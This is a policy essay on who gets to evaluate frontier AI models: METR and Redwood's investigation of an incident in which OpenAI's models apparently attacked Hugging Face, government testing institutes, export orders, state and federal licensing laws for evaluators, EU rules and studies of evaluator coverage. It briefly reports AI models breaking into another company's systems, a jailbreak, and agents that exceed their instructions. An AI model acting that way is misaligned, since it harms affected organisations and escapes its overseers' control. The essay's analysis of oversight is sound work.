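The investigation by METR and Redwood Research after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face is the best test of whether invited evaluators will criticise their host. OpenAI first planned for two days on site. Reuters reported that this grew to six days over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The researchers praised the access they eventually got.

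The researchers noticed missing data and pressed for it. They then published an unflattering report about OpenAI, their host, which is real evidence of independence. OpenAI deserves some credit for supplying the transcripts and for extending the visit, since it could have held the researchers to two days if it had wanted a superficial investigation.

The short visit still limited what the investigators could check. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They described the agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Under these conditions, an honest evaluator can miss something important partly because of the developer's deadline, even if nobody censors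 the report.

The researchers admitted that a fear of deterring developers had influenced their drafting, which also counts against full independence. Outsiders can't easily tell how much they softened the report, because only they and OpenAI have seen the earlier drafts. Hugging Face already knew that someone had broken into its systems, so OpenAI couldn't have kept the whole incident secret. A report that revealed an unknown failure would have been a harder test for both the researchers and OpenAI.

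Three months later, OpenAI still gave METR one of the four embedded places, though with a narrower scope than METR wanted. Redwood didn't get a place, but it may not have asked for one. METR's treatment is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a little-known university group that published something equally critical. METR is the most prominent evaluator and the hardest for OpenAI to drop, because its absence would have been news. The university group could lose its access without attracting attention.

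The investigation can't show what uninvited evaluators would have found. METR and Redwood both specialise in the danger of AI systems escaping human control, which made them a natural choice for this incident. An expert in workplace safety might have asked who approved the test and whether anyone had objected. The four November agreements have a similar emphasis, since they all concern models' alignment, their internal workings or the systems that monitor them. A researcher with an ordinary account can't find out how managers responded to a warning, for example, without the company's cooperation.

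## What happens when governments test models or choose the testers?

A developer can turn away a university group with few consequences, but refusing a government is harder. The government may be a customer, it controls exports, and it knows things about weapons that private groups don't. UK AISI and CAISI test models under voluntary agreements, yet developers have given them some of the deepest access of any outsiders. Governments can also influence who else gets access, as the US government did in 2026.

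### How the two institutes get access

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. It signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards.

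The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where testers need a security clearance. Specialists from other parts of government can join through the TRAINS Taskforce. Classified knowledge can make a test much more informative. For example, if a model suggests a way to make a nerve agent more stable, a private evaluator may be able to say only that the answer looks plausible, while a government chemist who has read classified research might know whether it would work.

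The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set out what it needs from developers in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. It wants access to the helpful-only version of a model as well as the one customers will get, and to be able to switch off safeguards and fine-tune. It also wants regular discussions with the company's own testers, including about their internal results. Some developers may not have met all of these requests. But OpenAI and Anthropic have shared details of their safety filters with UK AISI and its US counterpart, which suggests that the institutes get much of what they ask for.

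In return, UK AISI offers security that a small group would struggle to match. Its staff work in groups with named members, who see only what they need. It uses one code name for each main company and another for each pre-release test, and it regularly has its systems tested for weaknesses. It also designs its tests and drafts its reports before a model arrives, so preparation takes up little of the testing period.

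These voluntary agreements don't let either institute force a developer to hand over a model. But a company that refused CAISI would be refusing a government that can buy its products or restrict who may use them, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. UK AISI has less power over American companies, but it can offer them expertise and a large team. A two-person academic team has neither a government's power over companies nor that combination of expertise and staff.

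### How a government can tilt the pool

When a government tests models itself, it may take up time that developers could have spent helping other outside evaluators. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens. Government testing can also help those evaluators. UK AISI publicly released Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, so small groups don't have to build their own.

A government can instead choose a private partner. In 2025, the US institute chose Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. The institute and Scale's research lab were to develop new tests together, possibly in subjects such as maths, reasoning and coding. Developers of any size could then have Scale test their models and decide whether to share the results with government institutes.

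The partnership with Scale would spare the government the cost of building its own testing infrastructure and give small developers tests they might be unable to design. But it gave Scale an official endorsement that its competitors lacked, and Scale's announcement mentions no competition for the role. In June 2025, Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale, so a company whose models Scale might test became its largest outside investor. The partnership didn't stop anyone else from testing models, so any bias toward Scale came from the endorsement.

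Changing an institute's mandate affects what its own staff look for. In 2025, the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, with a focus on national security and helping industry. CAISI later renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. A new administration can change what the main American tester does without a new law. An institute that concentrates on hacking and weapons also has more reason to hire hackers and chemists than someone who studies discrimination.

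Clearance requirements usually exclude foreign citizens, however skilled they are, and an export order can exclude all of them at once.

### Who received the restricted models of 2026

The US government helped decide who received these models. Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and in April proposed adding roughly 70 more. The White House objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Officials cited security, and some also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve so many users without hampering the government's own use.

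The security concern had some basis. Lowenkron and Anderson (2026), in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*, reported that a small group of unauthorised users had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The concern about computing power was more awkward because it made the government a competitor for the access it was helping to ration. Agencies had a use for Mythos in defending their own networks, but Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, reported that in June the agencies' technology leaders still lacked clear White House direction on how to get and use it.

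On 2 June, President Trump gave the government a formal role in testing models and choosing who gets early access, through Executive Order 14409, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order tells agencies to create classified tests of models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government such a model up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. They can also volunteer to work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft proposed 90 days. According to a consultant cited by PPC Land, Trump delayed signing after objections from industry figures, including the venture capitalist David Sacks.

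The order expressly doesn't authorise a mandatory licensing scheme. Trusted partners are supposed to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, but the order doesn't specify whether they can include independent evaluators. If they can, the evaluators might have to wait up to 30 days for the government to finish, which could use up the time a developer had set aside for outside testing. Agencies may share their classified assessments with researchers "as appropriate", at their own discretion.

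On the day of the order, Anthropic announced that it had given Mythos to another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026). The White House's objection in April had therefore delayed a wider release by only a few weeks.

Ten days after Amazon reported a jailbreak, the US government used an export control directive to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to make sure it complied, called the jailbreak narrow, and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

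Taken literally, the order also covered UK AISI's foreign staff and any foreign doctoral student at an American university. It is unclear whether UK AISI lost access, but the order shows how quickly a government can exclude capable evaluators without considering them individually.

The administration then cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees, according to *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic's Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs* (Park, 2026). Access therefore depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality, which excluded even American researchers if they worked alone. By mid-July, the administration was deciding which companies could get new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

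These decisions mainly concerned companies that wanted to use the models, and there is no good evidence that the government chose evaluators based on their views. But evaluators need access to the same models, and whether an organization is an American company or agency is a poor guide to how well it can test them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models, assign an internal team to check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system.

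The Accord leaves the choice of auditor to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing. The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. These six large companies could therefore write the standards that their own auditors apply, and an evaluator with different methods might struggle to get work.

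The auditor's job is also fairly narrow. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An auditor could confirm that an alarm works as designed without checking whether it goes off early enough to help. The board committee receives the auditor's reports, but the commitment doesn't require anyone to publish them.

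The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law, and some statutes go further by licensing evaluators. For now, the Accord depends on the companies keeping their word. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By November, the administration still hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

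Some people in industry also worry about concentrating oversight. Earlier in September, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control it, AFP reported.

### Sacks's criticism of METR

Politicians and officials can also put pressure on the pool of evaluators by publicly attacking one of them. The closest example is from September 2026, when David Sacks questioned METR's independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, although he was by then a former White House adviser. Anthropic was negotiating with METR about embedded evaluations at the time. METR responds that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

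METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Some of its main donors have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI safety. METR also has donors outside that movement, including the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts.

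Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, made the more specific accusation that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund foundations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed this claim without verifying it. Moskovitz has said that his foundation holds all his Anthropic shares and that he gets no personal benefit from them. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations Bass named, wrote that the shares didn't literally go to Coefficient Giving.

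METR's answer deals with direct payments but doesn't rule out a donor whose foundation would have less money if Anthropic did badly. This could bias a report only if METR's staff cared about the donor's holdings or the donor pressured them. Nobody has shown that either happened, and METR's published findings on Anthropic's monitoring count against it. Free use of models doesn't tie METR specially to Anthropic, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta provide it too.

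Sacks's criticism came after months of conflict between Anthropic and the Trump administration, which had criticised the company for its ties to organisations that donate to liberal causes and for employing former Biden officials. This conflict doesn't make Sacks wrong about METR, but it is a reason to apply the same rules on funding and former employees to every evaluator, including those the administration likes.

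Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access that autumn despite political disapproval. A little-known group might have fared worse, because a developer that wanted federal contracts could have quietly chosen another evaluator.

### How independent are the state institutes?

A government institute doesn't need a developer's money, which removes one reason to be lenient. In August and September 2026, UK AISI published unfavourable findings on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, even though it depends on both companies for early access and publishing put that access at some risk. Its decision to publish is good evidence that a state tester can be independent of developers, but weaker evidence that it can be independent of the state, because neither company is British and finding dangers in their models helps the institute justify its budget.

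According to ABC News, the government hired and fired a CAISI director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August, the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems, and Congress was asking why. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

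Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget.

There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a finding. Unpublished tests can still lead developers to fix problems, and some results would be dangerous to publish. But without any reports, outsiders can't tell whether CAISSI is finding fewer problems or keeping more of them secret. CAISSI still publishes advice, and in October it worked with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA on a list of voluntary practices for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions. The list includes using independent external auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

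### What governments may leave untested

Government testers may be less willing to examine their own government's use of AI. In *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute named its priorities as misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and safeguards. None specifically covers the state's use of AI, although effects on society could include a government chatbot that gives bad advice about benefits. The institute said it looked for the most serious risks and tried not to duplicate others' work, so the omission doesn't show that it was protecting ministers.

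The evidence is clearer that governments narrow what their institutes study. When the British government renamed UK AISI in 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Both subjects matter when a state uses AI to assess benefit claims or monitor what people post online. Other researchers can still study them, but rarely get the access UK AISI does.

There seems to be no public evidence that either institute has refused to test a government system or suppressed a finding about one. But there is a clear conflict of interest. In April 2026, Anthropic and the Trump administration were in court over how the military uses the company's tools. If CAISI had found that a model was too unreliable for one of those uses, publishing the finding would have embarrassed the government that employs its staff and could have helped the company suing it.

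A private evaluator wouldn't have that conflict, but would find the work much harder. Anthropic can let METR examine a model but can't show METR the classified tasks a military customer uses the model for.

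## Do licensing laws for evaluators open the pool or close it?

Licensing moves part of the choice of evaluators from the developer to a public body. This opens the pool if a qualified group with no contacts at OpenAI can earn an official status that OpenAI has to respect. It closes the pool if the requirements match today's evaluators so closely that nobody else can meet them, because newcomers then face a legal barrier as well as the companies' habits. The measures passed or proposed by late 2026 differ widely in which effect they are likely to have.

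### What a licence could do

Most American proposals rely on the independent verification organisation (IVO), a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets stated safety criteria. Kalkar and colleagues support the idea but think lawmakers are moving ahead before the design is worked out. They want each finding to apply only to a specific version of a system in a specific use, so that a certificate for one model doesn't carry over to its successor.

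They also want the IVO, not the developer, to specify what access a test needs. A public oversight body would check that the request was proportionate. A developer that objected would have to propose an alternative, and if the two sides still disagreed, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. Neither California nor Illinois has created such an authority.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, has a similar scheme for researchers who want a platform's internal data. A national regulator vets the researchers, and the platform then has to provide the data or suggest another way to meet the request. They must show that they need the data and are independent of commercial interests. Because the regulator decides who qualifies, a platform can't reject a researcher merely for being a critic. But researchers must also be affiliated with a research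 organisation, so even this fairly open scheme excludes people who work alone.

### California's licence

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the requirements for designation as an independent verification organization (IVO). The agency must consider whether applicants can assess an AI system's risks and explain their methods, employ people with enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest, and stay free of control by the company they assess. That company can pay the IVO at market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result. Universities and nonprofits can apply, and the law doesn't cap the number of IVOs or require a minimum number of years in business.

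These terms are fairly open, but designation gives an IVO little power. The law expressly doesn't require developers to hire an IVO, and it gives an IVO no right to test a model. Every developer could turn away a newly designated university lab, leaving it with only the access an ordinary customer has. The lab might also be unable to pay for its tests. In *California is deciding who may verify AI*, Senator Jerry McNerney's office put the cost of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack at about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

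An earlier version of the bill would have made the licence much more valuable. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified when it injured someone. Developers would have had equally strong reasons to hire a licensed evaluator and to look for the most lenient one. The final law only makes an audit relevant evidence in such a case. The audit must follow a standard identified under the law, but the law doesn't say that a designated IVO must carry it out, so an unlicensed group's audit might also count.

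The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that the requirements were too loose because applicants didn't need a minimum level of experience, a record of comparable work, a recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. It has a point, since customers and courts may trust a state designation more than it deserves. But an experience requirement would make legal qualification depend on whether developers had invited a group to work with them before. In the invented example of 40 competent groups, ten of which had worked with developers, such a rule would raise those ten groups' share of the pool from 25% to 100%.

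The same letter warned that designating IVOs now could favour particular methods before the field has matured. This danger seems real, because applicants have to submit their proposed benchmarks and methods, which is easier for a group with a finished set of automated tests than for one that improvises attacks. The agency must also include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies in the working groups that help it write the criteria, but it need only consult universities, labour groups and consumer groups "as appropriate".

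From 1 January 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so an academic who tests a chatbot for a paper doesn't seem to need to register. Registering mostly involves paying a fee and disclosing one's services, certifications and procedures, which is closer to joining a public list than passing an exam. Registered auditors must still use competent staff, avoid auditing their own work, and keep former employees of the audited company off the audit for 12 months if they were responsible for what is being audited.

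The fee could matter more than the paperwork. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered all of this, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. With 1,000 auditors, each would pay $5,000 to $10,000. The final law caps total fees at the scheme's reasonable cost but doesn't require them to cover it, so the state could charge small groups less.

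AB 1405 also favours one established profession, accountancy. Licensed accountants and their firms count as meeting the law's independence and reporting standards if they follow their own profession's rules. If the agency finds that one of them has broken the law, the state accountancy board investigates the complaint. This spares accountants from following two sets of rules, and they have long experience of managing conflicts of interest. But following their profession's rules doesn't show that they know how to examine a frontier model.

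### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois took nearly the opposite approach. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. No agency licenses the auditors. The developer picks one that meets the requirements in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which include "demonstrated competence" and, as part of that, experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

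A young company or nonprofit that employs such experts could plausibly pass the Act's test, because the Act doesn't require it to have audited a frontier developer before. But the developer applies the test first, and an auditor it rejects can't appeal to any government agency.

The independence test is narrower than the one in California's AB 1405. It forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but doesn't define "financial interest". A shareholding clearly counts, though Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic might not, since a shared venture isn't obviously an interest in the other company. AB 1405 covers any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence, so it seems more likely to include the Accenture arrangement.

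The auditor has a right to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, but can redact it for reasons such as trade secrets and security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow.

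However, the audit checks whether the developer has followed the Act, including its own published safety framework. The auditor doesn't have to test a model, and "materials" may not include access to one. METR could use this right to find out whether a developer had skipped a promised test, but would have a weaker claim to run a new test of its own. The law gives no other evaluator access, though developers must disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model.

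### Connecticut's cap of five

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, creates a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five expert-led independent verification organizations (IVOs). The IVOs assess AI systems against the state's risk standards, and companies take part voluntarily. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a company that passes can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which gives it some reason to hire one of the five.

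A small pilot is easier to supervise, so a state that has never licensed AI evaluators might sensibly start with a few. But if 40 competent evaluators applied, at least 35 would miss out however good they were. The first five would gain experience, clients and influence over any permanent scheme. Their advantage wouldn't matter much for frontier models if developers ignored the pilot. But if other states copied it and courts gave weight to the certificates, Connecticut could have chosen the industry's leading firms largely without intending to.

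Virginia has so far only ordered a study of IVOs. A bill introduced in Ohio would let the state attorney general license them, and would let each IVO choose which risks to assess.

### The federal bills

Two federal measures would combine a licence with compulsory evaluation. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have CAISI license IVOs to audit frontier developers twice a year. Developers that broke its rules would face penalties of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. IVOs would be immune from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. This immunity could help small evaluators, which a single lawsuit might ruin, but it would also widen the gap between licensed and unlicensed evaluators.

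In July, the draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act, which divides the work between two kinds of evaluator. Licensed IVOs would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework is good enough, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. A separate auditor, brought in by the developer, would certify that the company follows its framework. "Very large" means annual revenue above $5 billion, according to PolicyRisk. Kalkar and colleagues say those developers would face an IVO assessment every six months.

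The division addresses a weakness of the Illinois law, which is that a developer could pass an audit by faithfully following a poor framework. It might also open the pool to two kinds of organisation, because accountants are well suited to checking compliance, while judging a framework requires people who understand the models.

The Commerce Department would issue the licences, with conflict-of-interest rules. That would let an administration that distrusted METR refuse it a licence, where before it could only criticise METR in public. The draft Great American AI Act would also have the Secretary of Commerce appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Developers could replace an evaluator that lost its licence, but the evaluator would have no other national government to apply to. The danger is greater if federal law also overrides state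 law, as the June draft would in part.

PolicyRisk also reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would monitor whether the market had enough evaluators. If the office counted refused applicants as well as licensed ones, it could produce some of the missing evidence on whether access controls shrink the pool.

Neither measure was law in October 2026. The House had referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in September. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

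### The European rules

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers developers one voluntary way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to use independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. The developer chooses the evaluators, who need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. Evaluators don't need a licence, so newcomers don't have to wait for one, but they also have no official status to show.

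The Code makes two main exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing if its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through a full assessment. It can also skip outside testing if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, such as through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. This could help evaluators the developer doesn't already know, because a developer that wants to claim nobody was available may have to advertise. But since the developer also judges who is qualified, it could advertise, reject everyone and use the exception.

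The Code also covers research after release. Signatories promise an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, to the models' chains of thought, and to versions with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for judging applications. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms are better than those of the $1,000 credit programmes and come close to the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024. Their value depends on what counts as an "adequate number", which the Code does not define.

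The Code is similarly vague about the depth of access. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" access can mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They match these meanings to their own three levels of access, from black-box to white-box. This is their interpretation, so a developer could still call black-box access appropriate for a model that an evaluator thinks needs more.

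Article 92 of the AI Act gives the European Commission a much stronger power, which it has been able to enforce since August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model itself if documents from the developer don't settle whether it complies with the Act, or if the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts, including members of its scientific panel, to run the evaluation. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can fine a developer that refuses.

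Article 92 requires the experts to be independent of all AI providers, so a person whom every developer dislikes could in principle get access. But experts get access only when the Commission opens an evaluation and chooses them. The article protects against favouritism by developers, but not by the Commission. It also gives no access to an academic who has a good idea for a test but no official mandate.

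| Measure | Who approves evaluators | Compulsory evaluation? | Who picks the evaluator | Right of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | State agency, from 2028 at the latest | No | Assessed company | None |
| California AB 1405 | Same agency, by registration from 2029 | No | Audited company | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Developer | Materials needed for the audit |
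| Connecticut HB 5222 | State department, at most five | No | Presumably the assessed company | None reported |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI | Yes, twice a year | Not reported | Not reported |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Department, for IVOs | Yes | Developer, for the compliance audit | Not reported |
| EU Code of Practice | Nobody | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | Developer | "Appropriate" access |
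| EU AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission | When the Commission decides | European Commission | API, source code and other means |

The American laws passed so far that approve evaluators don't give them access, and the one law that does give access lets the developer choose the evaluator. These laws do almost nothing for an outsider whom developers ignore today. Assigning evaluators to developers, perhaps with pooled funding, would help such outsiders more than a licence alone.

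### The credit rating agencies

The United States has tried official recognition before, with bond-rating agencies. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds if the ratings came from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". The SEC didn't formally define the term. Its staff accepted Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, then dealt with other agencies case by case through letters.

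The main test for official status was whether investors already relied widely on an agency's ratings. Newcomers struggled to pass it, because their ratings were less useful to investors without that status. SEC staff recognised four more agencies by the early 1990s, but after mergers only the original three remained in 2000.

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced this system with registration. An agency normally needs three years in business and statements from at least ten large investors who use its ratings. The SEC has 90 days to register the agency or begin proceedings to refuse it, and must give its reasons for refusing. Agencies can also register for particular classes of ratings, such as ratings of insurers or asset-backed securities.

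About ten agencies now have the status, but the three largest still accounted for roughly 95% of outstanding ratings in the SEC's reports from the early 2020s. Smaller agencies have done better in particular fields, such as insurance, where A.M. Best has long been a prominent rater.

The credit-rating market suggests that fair rules may not be enough to open a closed market. It is weaker evidence that official recognition closed the market, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's were already dominant in 1975. Investors like to compare bonds on a familiar scale backed by decades of records. The big three agencies kept most of the business even after Congress told federal regulators in 2010 to remove their references to ratings, so habit and reputation may have mattered more than the licence.

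Concentration could be weaker or stronger in AI evaluation than in credit rating. An evaluator's record loses value faster than a rating agency's, because a test written for last year's models may be useless on this year's, and that should help newcomers. But thousands of companies and governments issue bonds, while only a handful of developers build frontier models, so an evaluator could lose much of its work by upsetting one client. A rating agency can also use public accounts to rate an issuer that hasn't hired it, whereas an evaluator needs the developer to grant access to a model that exists only on the developer's servers.

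The capital rules also made recognised ratings valuable from the start. Nothing comparable yet requires anyone to use an IVO, so lawmakers still have time to set fair entry rules before a few firms become hard to replace.

### Keeping a licence open

Provisional licences would let new groups gain the experience they need for a full licence. A new group could run limited tests, perhaps under an established evaluator's supervision, and get a full licence after a set number of satisfactory reports. It could also show its competence on a model with planted flaws, as in the proficiency tests that Kalkar and colleagues recommend. But a provisional licence is useless if no developer will hire its holder. A law could reserve some assessments for new groups, starting with those that need only black-box access and so expose fewer secrets.

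Licences by specialty would let a biology group qualify without employing hackers. They would also make it harder to treat expertise in catastrophic risk as the only kind that counts. Illinois, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An expert on discrimination or disabled users would struggle to qualify under criteria built around that definition. The licence specialties could become outdated, so a law should let applicants propose new ones, much as Ohio's bill lets an IVO choose its risks.

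A licensing law shouldn't cap the number of evaluators once any pilot is over, because removing evaluators who perform badly is fairer than guessing in advance which five will perform well. If an agency can't supervise everyone, it can charge large firms more, inspect a random sample of reports and withdraw bad evaluators' licences. SB 813 requires California's agency to write procedures for suspending or removing an independent verification organization, for reasons that can include lapses in cybersecurity.

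Agencies should also publish their reasons for refusing applicants. AB 1405 requires written notice and a chance to respond before the state removes an auditor from its register, but SB 813 doesn't require the agency to explain why it rejected an applicant. Some reasons would have to stay confidential, such as a security weakness the applicant hasn't fixed, and a small group might not want its rejection made public. The agency could give the applicant the full explanation and publish a short, anonymous version. If it rejected five university labs for lacking experience and then licensed a new consultancy with no more experience than they had, the labs would have grounds for an appeal.

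## Does the make-up of the pool change what evaluations find?

The public learns more from opening the evaluator pool to new groups only if those groups find things that today's evaluators miss. The experiment with planted flaws described earlier would test this directly. The main studies of AI evaluators compare their topics, contacts and resources, so any effect on findings is an inference.

In the earlier invented example, an established group had a 5% chance of finding one of the flaws and an outside group had a 25% chance. A direct test would need about 49 attempts by each kind of group to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference at the usual 5% significance level. Seven groups of each kind could each search for seven planted flaws, but one group's attempts are related to each other, so more attempts would be needed. Anyone could run this test on an open-weight model,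 but only the developer could arrange it on an unreleased one, and the developer would have to admit groups it normally turns away.

### What different evaluators study

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers and outsiders publish on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each source's coverage of each topic from 0 to 3: 0 for no reported evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret. Two people independently scored 390 of the items to check how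 far they agreed.

Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. The gap appeared in all seven topics after a statistical model adjusted for developer, country and year. Depending on the topic, outsiders' odds of a higher score were roughly 9 to 106 times those of developers. The estimate for working conditions is uncertain because outsiders had published so little on it.

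Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They included a developer's report because the developer had released a model, whether or not the report mentioned bias. They found outside papers by searching for the topics, so a paper on bias was almost certain to score above 0 for bias. The scores also measure how much detail a source gives, so a flattering report can still score high.

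The study's ten interviews with people at AI developers are better evidence of what gets left out. One interviewee said that bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies don't report environmental effects because they don't want to look bad. These comments are a reason for someone other than the developer to evaluate a system, but they don't show that one outside group would find more than another.

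Reuel and colleagues also looked at reports that evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI had produced in cooperation with developers. They excluded these reports because they dealt with subjects, such as biosecurity, outside the study's seven topics. The study therefore can't compare the findings of invited and uninvited evaluators, but it suggests that the two groups seldom study the same subjects.

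System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, also cite a narrow group of evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps the 519 evaluations cited in 75 of these cards. Developers did 68% of them internally, leaving about 166 done by others. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports them. Developers write the cards and can leave out evaluations they didn't ask for, so the true range of outside work is wider.

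If invited evaluators concentrate on biosecurity and uninvited ones on bias, the topics most likely to go untested are those that require inside information but fall outside invited evaluators' specialities. Only 8% of developers' reports in the Reuel study covered the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and outsiders hardly covered them at all. An outsider can't find out how many labellers a company used, or in which countries, unless the company discloses it. Outsiders also rely on disclosure to assess energy use. One interviewee said that some computing providers won't even reveal a data centre's zip code, which makes its emissions hard to estimate. Reuel and colleagues found that developers' environmental reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023.

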